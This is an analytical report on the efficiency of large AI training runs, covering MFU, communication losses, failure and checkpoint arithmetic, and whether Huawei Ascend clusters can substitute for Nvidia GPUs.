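Even when an H100 only multiplies matrices, it reaches about 80% of its peak, according to an estimate cited in *Deep Ignorance*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives typical losses of 10% to 15% for communication among 64 GPUs and 15% to 25% for gaps in a four-stage pipeline. Multiplying the 80% by what remains after the midpoint of each loss range gives 0.80 × 0.875 × 0.80, or 56% of the peak. The best H100 measurements are close to that.

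Operations that do little arithmetic for each byte they move lower the figure further. The Shenzhen team recorded one training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. The record contains more than 206,000 runs of small programs called kernels. Kernels for large matrix multiplications kept the chips' matrix units busy about 85% to 95% of the time. But about a quarter of the computing time went to sparse attention, which uses only a few selected earlier tokens. In the slowest sparse-attention kernel, the arithmetic units worked less than 10% of the time, and most of the rest went to locating and moving data. Converting numbers between formats took another 6% of the computing time.

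Communication kernels took 52% of kernel time in that record, though some of them ran alongside computation. Nearly half of the communication time came from tensor and data parallelism, and 37% came from the pipeline, where chips often waited for the previous stage. Expert traffic accounted for only 14.5%, which the team credits to the supernode's fast network.

Uneven expert loads slow training because the other chips must wait for the busiest one. If the busiest chip's experts receive 30% more tokens than average, the layer takes about 30% longer to run, and a chip with an average load is idle for 23% of that longer run. Speed tests can miss this slowdown. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports throughput on up to 512 B300s, but cautions that its figures do not show the speed a model would reach with a learned router, the component that assigns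 tokens to experts.

A slow chip or link has the same effect. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and hardware faults can last much longer. A bad link that makes the whole run 20% slower for 72 minutes loses as much work as a 14-minute stop, and it is harder to notice. Poor placement can slow a job even more. According to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, scattering a 512-GPU job at random across a cluster can make it two to three times slower.

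All of these losses make steps longer, so they show up in MFU. Crashes and restarts belong in the productive-time share.

### One throughput, several MFUs

In July 2026, NVIDIA announced a record for pretraining DeepSeek-V3 of 1,648 trillion useful operations per second on each of 256 B300 GPUs in GB300 racks. The model FLOPs utilization (MFU) depends on which of the chip's peak rates this figure is divided by.

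| Peak per GPU (trillion operations per second) | Resulting MFU |
|---|---|
| 2,250 (BF16, the figure Olmo-core's developers use for B300s in eight-GPU servers) | 73% |
| 2,500 (BF16, from the specifications of the 72-GPU rack) | 66% |
| 5,000 (FP8) | 33% |
| 15,000 (FP4) | 11% |

The run probably did most of its arithmetic in FP8, as an earlier Nvidia run of the same model on H100s did. If so, 33% of the chips' capacity reached the model.

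Some researchers deliberately calculate MFU from the BF16 peak even when a run is not entirely in BF16. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this for FP4 runs, and Olmo-core's developers do it for a recipe that mixes formats. Twice the MFU then always means training twice as fast on the same chip, but MFU is no longer a share of what the chip could do in the formats used.

The count of operations matters too. *Format-Aware Fusion* uses a common formula that adds a term for attention:

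**operations per token = 6 × (parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 × layers × width × text length**

Embedding parameters turn tokens into lists of numbers and need almost no arithmetic. Width is the length of those lists. For a model with eight billion parameters reading 8,192 tokens at a time, the formula gives 57.9 billion operations per token, compared with 48.2 billion at six operations per parameter. An MFU of 40% under the simpler rule therefore becomes 48% under the formula, with no change in speed. The attention term overstates the work, because it includes comparisons with later tokens, which a text model ignores and good software skips. Without them, the MFU would be about 43%.

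Counting repeated work, which MFU should exclude, would also inflate the figure. Recomputing the whole forward pass raises the total from six operations per parameter to eight, so counting all eight would raise the MFU by a third.

### What measurements show

The most detailed public comparison on H100s is Patel and Nishball's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (SemiAnalysis, 2025). They used Nvidia's test scripts on an internal Nvidia cluster, so their results reflect what a well-tuned system can do. They found that MFU on one of Google's older H100 cloud services was 10% below average for a dense model and 15% to 20% below for a mixture-of-experts model.

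The table adds results for other chips and models, each measured against the chip's peak for the number format shown. The DeepSeek-V3 percentages are reported throughput divided by the FP8 peak. The formats for the Ascend runs are assumptions based on the chips' lack of native FP8 support.

| Model | Chips | Date | Format | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 6,144 TPU v4 | 2022 | BF16 | 46% |
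| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's own run | about 16,000 H100 | 2024 | BF16 | 41% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, benchmark | 128 H100 | January 2024 | BF16 | 34% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, benchmark | 128 H100 | December 2024 | BF16 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, benchmark | 2,304 H100 | 2025 | BF16 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, benchmark | 2,304 H100 | 2025 | FP8 | 43% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | 2025 | BF16 | 30% |
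| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, further training | up to 400 H100 | January 2026 | BF16 | 20–21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | March 2026 | FP8 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 B300 | July 2026 | FP8 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training | about 1,000 Ascend 910C | mid-2026 | BF16 | 34% |

The March 2026 result comes from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software. The mixture-of-experts model reached 19% MFU, compared with 43% for the dense Llama on the same chips in the same format, which suggests how much a mixture-of-experts design can lower MFU. Such a model does less arithmetic per token but still has to send tokens between chips.

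Using FP8 lowers MFU but still speeds up training. In the Llama benchmarks, 43% of the FP8 peak is about 850 trillion operations per second, compared with 534 trillion for 54% of the BF16 peak. The chips trained 1.6 times as fast in FP8, although the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak.

Small models can also have low MFUs. The Qwen3 figures come from *Mecellem Models* (2026), a project to train models for Turkish law. They already exclude time spent saving and testing the model. With 1.7 billion parameters spread over hundreds of GPUs, each chip probably had too little arithmetic to keep it busy.

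Cluster size made little difference in the tests. Going from 64 to about 2,000 H100s lowered the BF16 MFU of a 70-billion-parameter Llama from 54.5% to 53.7%, and its FP8 MFU from 38.1% to 35.5%. NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 run kept 98.5% of its speed per GPU when scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. Meta's 41% MFU on about 16,000 GPUs is well below the later benchmark's 54%, though older software and the conditions of a real run may explain part of the gap. When Meta switched to texts of 131,072 tokens, MFU fell to 38% because the chips had to exchange more data.

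The public figures for Google's chips are old. PaLM's 46% utilization was measured on TPUs three generations older than the TPUv7, and it is weak evidence of how efficiently current TPUs train mixture-of-experts models.

### How much software changes

Both GPT-3 rows use the same 128 H100 GPUs, but training became 57% faster, which is like adding 73 GPUs. The speedup came from software. Over 2024, Nvidia's engineers merged kernels to avoid unnecessary trips to memory and wrote communication routines that occupy less of the chip. By the time of the faster run, the H100 had been in mass production for two years.

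Blackwell chips have gone through the same process, only faster. According to NVIDIA, six months of software work made DeepSeek-V3 train 1.5 times as fast on GB300 racks with Megatron Core. The gain was about sixfold with TorchTitan and nearly tenfold with JAX, both open training programs. The larger gains are partly due to slow starting speeds. JAX ended at 1,025 trillion operations per second, so it must have started at little more than 100 trillion, around 2% of the FP8 peak.

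*Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) describes new software for expert layers that combines communication and computation. When its developers switched to it in their production system and changed nothing else, training on 512 B300s became 41% faster.

Software gains can also make new chips look better than they are. NVIDIA presents its record as roughly three times the throughput of the previous generation, comparing 1,648 trillion with an early result of 606 trillion on GB200 racks. But by March 2026, Megatron Core had reached 1,048 trillion on GB200. The record is 1.6 times that result, and some of the difference may still come from later software.

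### The arithmetic of failure

In a run that depends on every chip, one failure can stop them all, so more chips mean more stops.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 is the classic case. In 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, 35 of which Yoshizawa attributes to network switches and cables. Fifty-four days are 1,296 hours, so the run stopped every 3.1 hours on average. With 16,384 GPUs, that makes one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, or 5.8 years of work by a single GPU. If failures are independent and equally likely on every chip:

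**expected time between interruptions = GPU-hours per interruption ÷ number of GPUs**

At Meta's rate, a server with eight GPUs would run for almost nine months without stopping, while a cluster of 100,000 would stop every half hour.

Frequent checkpoints (saved copies of the model) reduce the work lost in a crash but take time themselves. Suppose a save pauses training for C minutes and happens every T minutes, a restart takes R minutes, and the run fails every M minutes. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so:

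**lost share of time ≈ C ÷ T + (T ÷ 2 + R) ÷ M**

The loss is smallest when T is the square root of 2 × C × M. The table assumes that a save pauses training for 30 seconds and a restart takes five minutes.

| GPUs | Time between interruptions | Best time between saves | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 49 hours | 54 minutes | 2% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | about 35% |

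The middle row fits Meta's report of more than 90% effective training time. The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula is less accurate when failures are this frequent, but it shows that a lab could not simply run Meta's 2024 set-up on six times as many chips.

Nearly half of the loss in the last row is restart time. Cutting restarts from five minutes to one would lower the total from 35% to 21%. Faster restarts depend partly on detecting the failure promptly. In the *FailBench* (2026) tests, which used PyTorch, the most common training software, recovery could not begin after one worker crashed until the others had waited out a 600-second timer. That ten-minute delay hardly matters for a cluster that fails every two days, but it would take up a third of the time on one that fails every half hour.

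A lab can also use a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, which avoids stopping the whole cluster when a chip fails. In a simulation, the chips stayed 88% productive while failing at nearly six times Meta's rate.

### Reliability since Llama 3

Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks made the problem worse for a while. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that not even the most experienced operators had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper backplane that carries NVLink traffic between the GPUs was still unreliable after long testing, and operators complained that they lacked good tools for finding faults. Frontier labs were using H100s, H200s and TPUs for their large runs instead.

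Blackwell systems have since handled much larger jobs. In a 2026 round of industry benchmarks, NVIDIA's cloud partners ran single jobs on up to 8,192 Blackwell GPUs. These jobs show that the software works at that scale, but they are too short to give much idea of how often a run would fail over several weeks.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the training of a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Reflection AI, with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. Over 21.9 days on B300s, the productive-time share was 77.0%. It was 73.2% before engineers fixed the main problems and 92.3% afterward. If those two periods make up the whole 21.9 days, the second lasted only four or five days, so its higher share is weaker evidence of what the system can sustain.

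Reflection ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 GPUs in GB300 racks, about a year after Patel and Nishball found no large runs on the previous generation of racks. Most of those GPUs did not have to stay synchronized, because the system generated answers and updated the model asynchronously. That makes failures easier to handle than in pretraining.

Older kinds of system have done even better. ByteDance's engineers reported a productive-time share of 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, and Google reported in 2025 that its TPUs spent 93.4% of the Gemini 2.5 run computing. Companies define the share slightly differently, but figures above 90% are possible with thousands of chips.

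### Training on Ascend chips

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a collection of software that Nvidia has built up since 2007. The counterpart for Huawei's Ascend chips is CANN, which Epoch AI judges to be far less mature. *SLAI T-Rex* describes two difficulties in programming Ascend chips. Engineers and AI coding tools can learn from a great deal of public CUDA code, but much less Ascend code. Each Ascend kernel also needs two matching parts, one that runs on the chip and one that schedules the work from the server's ordinary processor.

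In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the company never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. The sources blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and weak software. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference.

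Huawei's own engineers had more success that year. They trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend processors and reported an MFU of about 30%. So Ascend chips could be used to train a large mixture-of-experts model, at least by a team that knew them thoroughly and could design the model around them, whereas DeepSeek had to move a system it had built for Nvidia's chips.

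A 2026 case is closer to DeepSeek's situation. On 5 June, the Shenzhen government announced that a local team had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs with an MFU above 30% (reported in 金融界, *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型*, 2026). James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, put the cluster at about 1,000 chips. The primary source, *SLAI T-Rex*, appeared in July and reports an MFU of 34.22%.

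The team had started at 11.67% with the open-source recipe for the model, so its work made training 2.9 times as fast. The main changes were:

- splitting attention layers across two processors instead of four, which reduced tensor traffic;
- dividing the pipeline more finely to shorten the gaps;
- moving the optimiser's records to the servers' ordinary memory, which freed HBM for larger batches;
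- merging small kernels, and using an AI agent to rewrite slow ones.

Merging kernels helped because the chips no longer had to write intermediate results to memory and immediately read them back. One merged kernel ran almost nine times as fast as the separate kernels it replaced. The agent improved the sparse-attention kernels, which took the most time, by only 9% to 24%.

The result is good evidence on MFU, but post-training is a much shorter job than pretraining. The final training set for the specialised model had fewer than 10,000 examples. To test stability, the team ran 800 steps of a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 128 processors, and no step failed. Even at Meta's failure rate, a cluster that size would run for more than two weeks between interruptions. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chipmakers still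 struggle with training much more than with inference.

The strongest claim that Chinese chips can train reliably at scale comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips without returning to an earlier checkpoint because of a training error. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds this plausible but notes that Meituan has not disclosed the run's MFU, failure rate or length.

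DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to a leaked transcript. Cunningham considers that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference. For training, he estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much as Huawei's 910C or 950DT, and he thinks DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

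That may change. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its core programs, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and expert traffic. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested an Ascend 950PR and called Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". This contradicts Epoch AI's judgement less than it seems to, because DeepSeek's engineers have done for their own models what the Shenzhen team had to do by hand. A developer with a different model design may still start nearer to 12% than 34%.

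The next test is a full pretraining run. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper whose industry sources say DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the chip would be the Ascend 950.

### The combined factor and the gap between chips

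Few developers publish both MFU and the productive-time share for the same run. The last column of the table multiplies the two.

| Run | MFU | Productive-time share | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B on H100s | 41% | about 90% | 37% |
| Beam on B300s, all 21.9 days | 21% | 77% | 16% |
| Beam on B300s, after the fixes | 21% | 92% | 19% |
| Large run on Ascend chips (Cunningham's assumptions) | 30% | 40–75% | 12–23% |

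The share of peak that reaches the model differs 2.3-fold between the two runs with measured values for both factors, and both runs used Nvidia chips. Much of that difference probably comes from the models, since Llama is dense and Beam activates less than 5% of its parameters for each token. Cunningham's most pessimistic case for Ascend widens the range to threefold. At the high end, combining the best benchmark MFU with ByteDance's 97% would give 52%, but nobody has reported both in one run.

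Peak throughput varies more than utilisation. A B300 has five times the BF16 peak of an Ascend 950DT and 3.2 times that of a 910C, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. Good software and reliable hardware could therefore make up for a twofold gap in peak, such as the one between the H100 and the 950DT. They could make up for a fivefold gap only if the stronger chips ran at far lower utilisation than any system in the table. Cunningham's estimate of eight to ten suggests that utilisation currently widens Nvidia's lead in training.

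## Using many weaker chips in place of fewer strong ones

Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does as much training as eight to ten Ascend chips, so a developer could in principle match a cluster of GB300s by using eight to ten times as many Ascends. Jensen Huang made roughly this argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China, and Huawei has built its product line around the idea.

### The argument and its premises

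Huang began by pointing out that chips can share the work. "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" he asked Dwarkesh Patel. He also said that using more chips makes up for their being weaker, since in his view China's 7-nanometre chips are essentially equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which labs trained most of today's models. Patel objected that a 910C has only a half to a third of an H200's performance, and Huang replied, "They use twice as many." (The gap is smaller on paper, where the 910C has 79% of the H200's peak BF16 performance and 67% of its memory bandwidth.) To make up for the slower memory, Huang said, Huawei can connect its chips with optical links, much as Nvidia connects 72 GPUs in a rack. Finally, he treated China's energy as free.

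Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, reached the same conclusion by a different argument in his 2025 keynote. He said mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei has to get its computing power from the manufacturing processes available to it, by linking many chips into SuperPoDs that work as one computer. His argument depends more on the links between chips than on energy. He said existing technology offered only about a fifth of the bandwidth a SuperPoD needs between cabinets, and ordinary optical cables were too unreliable. Huawei (2025) called interconnect a major bottleneck for large AI systems and said its own protocol, UnifiedBus, had overcome it.

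The claim that training can be divided is sound, because labs already spread runs over tens of thousands of chips and the theoretical limits are far higher. Both men's arguments also depend on the extra chips existing. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions", while Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best test of the remaining claims, which are about chip numbers and links.

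### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's rack

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's system with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's first Blackwell rack. The table uses petaFLOP/s, or quadrillions of operations per second. The GB200's memory capacity is calculated from the ratio they give between the two systems.

| | One 910C | One GB200 GPU | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | 910Cs needed per GPU |
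|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak (petaFLOP/s) | 0.78 | 2.5 | 300 | 180 | 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 8 | 1,229 | 576 | 2.5 |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | about 190 GB | 49 TB | about 14 TB | 1.5 |

Huawei's system has 5.3 times as many chips, which more than makes up for each chip being weaker. The last column also shows that the number of weak chips needed to match a strong one depends on what is measured. The 910C is furthest behind in arithmetic and closest in memory capacity.

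A system of 384 910Cs keeps part of its lead in peak arithmetic during training. At the 34% MFU that the Shenzhen team reached, it would do about 102 petaFLOP/s of useful work. A GB200 rack would do about 75 petaFLOP/s at the speed Megatron Core had reached by March 2026, and a GB300 rack would do about 119 at the speed of NVIDIA's July record. At these speeds, matching one GB200 GPU would take about four 910Cs, and matching one GB300 GPU would take about six, before counting failures. These ratios are rough because the speeds come from different models and different kinds of training.

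Using weaker chips requires a much bigger machine. CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, four of them with switches, and draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's single-rack NVL72. It also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to convert electrical signals to light and back. Most of these are for the scale-up network, where the NVL72 uses copper instead. Matching just the 180 petaFLOP/s of one NVL72 would take 231 of the 910C chips and about 4,200 transceivers.

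In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, with 256 H100s connected by optical links, but never put it into production. Patel, Nishball and Xie write that it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable because of all the transceivers and the second layer of switches. Nvidia's chips were strong enough that it could drop the design, but Huawei has no comparable alternative. Customers have bought Huawei's 384-chip systems, and the company had installed more than 300 of them by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later.

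### The Atlas 950, the Atlas 960 and Rubin

The Atlas 950 that Huawei sells today is much smaller than the one it announced. Xu's 2025 plan was for 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, but Huawei's product page lists configurations of 64 or 1,024 chips. The first working system Huawei showed, in July 2026, had 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets, with a design that supports up to 8,192 (凤凰网科技, *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署*, 2026). *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) describes a row of 20 cabinets, so the other four probably held network equipment.

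Published figures for the Atlas 960 conflict because Huawei changed its plans. In 2025 Xu announced 15,488 chips for the last quarter of 2027, and Epoch AI's comparison still uses those numbers. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that his colleague Wang Tao launched the system in September 2026 with 4,096 chips. The newer figure is better to use because it describes an actual product.

The chip's release date is also easy to confuse with the system's. Huawei expects the Ascend 960DT chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. It plans to sell the air-cooled system in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*. The full system is therefore due about when Huawei originally said, but with roughly a quarter of the chips it originally planned.

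The next table gives computing speed in exaFLOP/s (1,000 petaFLOP/s). The memory bandwidth figure for the Atlas 960 assumes that its chip has twice the bandwidth of the 950DT, as Xu said in 2025.

| System | Chips | FP8 peak (exaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (thousand TB/s) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) | 72 | 0.36 | 0.6 | On sale |
| NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.26 | 1.6 | In production |
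| Atlas 950, as shown | 1,024 | 1 | 4.1 | In commercial use |
| Atlas 950, largest planned | 8,192 | 8 | 33 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Atlas 960 | 4,096 | 8 | about 33 | Planned for late 2027 |

Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack, which was earlier called the NVL144 because Nvidia counted the two dies in each GPU separately. That figure applies to the 8,192-chip version. The 1,024-chip version has less FP8 computing power than one Rubin rack but 2.6 times the memory bandwidth.

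Comparing single systems also favours the company that builds the larger one. A lab can buy seven Rubin racks, which together would have slightly more FP8 computing power than Huawei's 160 cabinets. The size of a scale-up domain affects how fast chips exchange data, but it is a poor measure of how much computing a buyer can get.

A Rubin chip has about eight times the peak BF16 throughput of an Ascend 950DT and 17.5 times its peak FP8 throughput. Using ten times as many chips, the higher figure in Huang's "4x, 10x", would make up for the BF16 gap but not the FP8 gap. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia also plans to enlarge its domains to 576 GPUs with Rubin Ultra in 2028, so Huawei's advantage in system size may shrink.

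Huawei has improved the optical parts since CloudMatrix. The Atlas 960 converts signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip, in a unit called Hi-ONE, and needs 1.3 of these units per chip, compared with 18 transceivers in CloudMatrix. 杨 reports that 5,500 units replace 48,000 ordinary modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs between failures. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules, but 48,000 fits the stated capacities better, because 5,500 units at 7.2 terabits per second carry about as much as 48,000 modules at 0.8 terabits per second. If the units work as well as Huawei says, they solve many of the problems that made Nvidia's 2022 design unattractive.

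### Two imaginary countries

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies to Huang with a thought experiment in which two countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, each have 2 million H100-equivalents.

| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier chips, such as Blackwell | 300,000, in a few purpose-built sites | 50,000, scattered over several clusters |
| Middle tier | 600,000 H100s and H800s | 450,000 older Hopper chips and Ascends |
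| Older and weaker chips | 650,000 | almost 6.5 million |
| Total | 1.55 million | about 7 million |

ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models while Huaweiopolis cannot, and that more chips will not close the gap.

How far that conclusion holds depends on the size of the next generation of models. A training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 8,700 B300s running in FP8 at 33% MFU and 90% productive time. That much compute was enough for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Huaweiopolis has almost six times as many frontier chips as that run would need, and if it could gather a fifth of them in one place, it could train such a model without using its weaker chips.

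A run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next one, would take about 130,000 B300s. Nvidiana has enough of these, but Huaweiopolis would have to draw on its weaker chips. If it used H20s, which make up part of its lowest tier, it would need 1.8 million of them in a single run, assuming 40% MFU and 90% productive time. If each chip failed as often as Meta's H100s did, there would be a failure about every 100 seconds, and ordinary training could not restart that fast. At this scale, ChinaTalk is right that having more chips does not help, at least without a method that lets the rest of the cluster keep training after a failure.

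### Weak chips and scattered chips

Huaweiopolis's chips are weaker, are spread across different places and have slower links, and some were never meant for training. ChinaTalk attributes the country's problems to number formats, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth, but using weaker chips does not necessarily bring all of these problems.

The point about number formats is correct, but the problem lies mainly in how computing power is counted. At 8-bit precision, the B300's peak is about 3.3 times that of a 910C. But the 910C has no native FP8, so it would probably train in BF16 while the B300 trains in FP8, which widens the gap to 6.4 times. Two countries with equal 8-bit totals could therefore differ twofold in usable training arithmetic. The problem is smaller for the Ascend 950, which supports both FP8 and FP4. Nvidia's lead over that chip grows from fivefold in FP8 to almost sevenfold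 in FP4.

Weak chips tend to have more memory bandwidth relative to their computing power than strong ones. A fleet of 910Cs has about 4 terabytes per second for each H100-equivalent, compared with 3.2 for B300s and almost 27 for H20s. With equal total computing power, Huaweiopolis would therefore have more memory bandwidth than Nvidiana. ChinaTalk seems to have this backwards when it says that slow memory would leave much of Huaweiopolis's computing power unused in inference.

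ChinaTalk adds, correctly, that no network can feed a chip data as fast as the chip's own memory can, but a system like CloudMatrix doesn't need its network to be that fast. Each chip reads its share of the model from its own memory, and the network carries only the much smaller intermediate results. Zuo and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1 this way on 160 chips.

The network argument is the strongest of the three, because weaker chips have to divide the work more finely. Its size depends on the links. CloudMatrix has about 40% more link bandwidth per BF16 operation than a GB200 rack, so weak chips do not have to come with a weak network. The finer division still costs something, as the earlier Llama example shows. There, 16,384 B300s needed about a second of arithmetic per step and 0.26 seconds for tensor traffic. About 52,000 910Cs have the same total peak, and engineers could use the extra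 chips in two ways:

- They could cut each layer into 26 parts instead of eight. Each chip would do less arithmetic but send about as much data as before, over links less than half as fast. Tensor traffic would take 0.65 seconds, and the whole step would take about 30% longer.
- They could run 3.2 times as many copies of the model. Each copy would then have five micro-batches instead of 16, and the gaps in the pipeline would grow from 19% of the step to 43%, even with four groups of layers per stage.

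A batch 3.2 times larger would avoid both losses, as long as it stayed below the critical batch size. So on a good network the penalty is perhaps a third, much less than the "crippling" limit ChinaTalk describes. With ordinary eight-chip servers joined by slow links, the 26-part division would send data over those links at every layer, and "crippling" would be a fair description.

Spreading chips across many sites is a separate problem that would affect strong chips just as much. If Nvidiana's 300,000 Blackwells sat in 60 sites of 5,000, no single site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Dedicated fibre can join large sites at a loss of around 5% if the batch is large enough, and a government or company can also move chips or build a bigger site. These remedies don't make weak chips stronger, so two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents can need different things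 if one has weak chips in one place and the other has strong chips in many.

### Whether slow links can stop a model from learning

ChinaTalk goes further and says that slow communication can make training unstable or keep the model from converging on good parameters, because gradient updates arrive late or out of step.

In synchronous training, which most large pretraining runs use, the chips update the parameters only once they have the gradients from every copy of the model. A late gradient therefore delays the step without changing its result. A run on slower links goes through the same steps and ends with the same model, apart from small rounding differences if the chips add the numbers in a different order. If a link fails altogether, the software times out and the run stops.

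Slow links can still make a training run impractical. In the earlier example of two sites joined by a 10-gigabit connection, Llama's 930,000 steps would take roughly 19 years.

Asynchronous training methods don't make chips wait for one another, so some updates reach the model late. Tests of one such method, Decoupled DiLoCo, showed some loss of quality, though mostly a small one. The danger ChinaTalk describes is therefore real for some methods, but engineers can avoid it by making chips wait, which slows the run.

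A faulty chip sometimes returns wrong numbers without crashing, which can damage the model being trained, however fast the links between chips are. This is more likely to happen in a cluster with eight times as many chips.

### How much system design can recover

Huawei responds that a large supernode keeps most of the heavy traffic on fast links. At the September 2026 conference, the company said that communication takes more than 40% of training time in clusters of conventional servers. It gave two figures for the improvement in a cluster of 100,000 chips. 杨 reports a Huawei laboratory simulation in which supernodes of about 4,000 chips raised MFU 2.75-fold over eight-chip servers. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, reports an increase from 20% to 35%, or 1.75-fold.

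The smaller figure is easier to believe. If communication takes 43% of the time and a better network removes all of it, the same work takes 57% as long, which is a 1.75-fold gain. A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take 64% of the time, or another improvement as well. Even the 1.75-fold gain assumes almost no communication delay remains, so it is probably close to a best case.

Huawei's own projections show some loss of efficiency as systems grow. In 2025 Xu said the 15,488-chip Atlas 960 would process 15.9 million training tokens per second and the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 would process 4.91 million. The Atlas 960 would therefore process 3.2 times as many tokens with about 3.8 times the peak arithmetic speed, which is roughly 14% less training for the same peak speed. Neither system existed yet, and Xu did not name the model, but a loss of that size would hardly undermine the case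 for large systems.

Measurements at a smaller scale are consistent with this. The Shenzhen team's MFU on Ascend 910Cs was about the same as NVIDIA's on B300s, though the jobs were different and NVIDIA measured against a higher FP8 peak. Epoch AI accepts that Huawei's system engineering could narrow the gap in practice, but sees too little evidence from production workloads to assume that it cancels the disadvantage of weaker chips. This caution seems right for clusters of 100,000 chips, because Huawei has published a simulation and a claim at that size but no documented run.

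### When substitution works and what it costs

Weak chips can replace strong ones in a single training run under the following conditions:

- One operator controls enough chips, at one site or at a few large sites with dedicated fibre.
- The scale-up network is large and fast enough to hold the finer division of each layer.
- The batch can grow with the number of chips.
- Engineers have adapted the model's software to the chip, as the Shenzhen team did.
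- The cluster can recover from failures much faster than Meta's did in 2024, or keep working through them.

With Cunningham's assumptions for Ascend (30% MFU and 40% to 75% productive time), a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take 73,000 to 137,000 Ascend 910C chips, or 190 to 360 CloudMatrix systems. The same run would take 8,700 B300s. Huawei says it has installed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix systems, so China probably has enough for such a run, but they belong to many different customers.

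With 18 optical transceivers per chip, the Ascend cluster would contain between 1.3 million and 2.5 million of them. The B300s would fill about 120 racks with copper links inside, and would need optics only for the network between racks.

At Meta's failure rate, and with the same save and restart times as before, a cluster of 8,700 GPUs would stop every 5.8 hours and lose about 7% of its time. A cluster of 73,000 chips would stop every 42 minutes and lose about 27%, close to the most favourable of Cunningham's assumptions. These estimates assume that an Ascend is as reliable as an H100 and that the extra optics cause no additional failures. Huawei claims 99.8% availability for one Atlas 960. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 24 of these systems, and if they failed independently, all 24 would be working at once about 95% of the time.

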